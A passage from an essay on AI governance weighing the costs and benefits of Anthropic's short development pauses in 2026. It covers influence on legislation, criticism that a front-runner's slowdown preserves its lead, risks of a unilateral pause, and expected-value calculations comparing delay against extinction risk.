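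Influence on law could matter more than any of these, since a law would also bind rivals. Amodei published his second essay, with five principles for legislation, weeks before the Democrats take control of Congress. Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American AI legislation had largely stalled until then. By following a short waiting period itself, Anthropic can show legislators that the rule is workable, and Lifland sees value in the practice. The one sign of influence so far is a White House accord on superintelligence, which advocated similar steps across the industry after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, though the accord may have had other causes.

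Legislators also have reason to be wary of advice from the front-runner, because a rule that slows everyone equally can preserve the leader's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it called for a slowdown, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

### How a lone pause could backfire

The obvious danger of a pause is that a less careful rival takes the lead. A developer with a six-month lead would still be comfortably ahead after a six-week pause, but the same pause could erase the smaller leads that are common among American companies. The 2026 pauses are too recent and too short to show whether pausing lets a less careful rival take the lead.

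A pause might also reduce revenue, and with it the influence that comes from commercial success. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The delay did not affect the models already on sale, and investors were not alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and if the pause did cost Anthropic little, it was also a weaker signal to rivals.

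wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, fears that a pause would break the momentum of investment and perhaps end the chance of superintelligence for good. That is an argument about a general halt, and a rise in the shares of the one company that slowed down gives it no support.

Larsen and colleagues warn of a subtler problem, an overhang of better methods that a developer finds during a pause but doesn't use, and that a rival could steal. They judge such a delay harmful overall only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained at first.

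### When a short delay is worth its cost

A delay of two or three days does very little harm. Bostrom's planner assumes that people will live 1,400 years after a successful launch, and does not discount the future. At a 20% risk of extinction, a year's delay is as bad for this planner as an extra 1.9 percentage points of risk, and a delay of two and a half days is as bad as an extra 0.013 points. With a 3% discount rate, the same short delay is as bad as an extra 0.009 points.

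If safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, two and a half days of it remove about 0.014 points, so the gain and the loss from the delay almost cancel. The same is true of a six-week delay, with a gain of 0.24 points and a loss of 0.22, because both grow with the length of the delay. The balance depends on the size of the risk. At a 50% risk, the gain from a short delay is more than four times the loss, and at 5% it is less than a quarter of the loss.

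The comparison changes if a pause redirects effort to safety as well as gaining time. If Anthropic's extra safety work lowered the risk by even 0.1 points, the benefit would be over seven times the loss from waiting two and a half days. For the planner concerned with humanity's long-term survival, the loss from waiting is far smaller still.

A developer must also consider the chance of losing its lead. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley, supposed that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and 60% if a rival does, which makes stopping permanently a bad bet. If a short pause has a chance z of handing the lead to the rival, it is worthwhile only if it raises Anthropic's own chance of success by more than 0.2z/(1 − z). That is about one percentage point if z is 5%, and nearly seven if z is 25%. Six weeks of safety work could plausibly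 add one point, but probably not seven.
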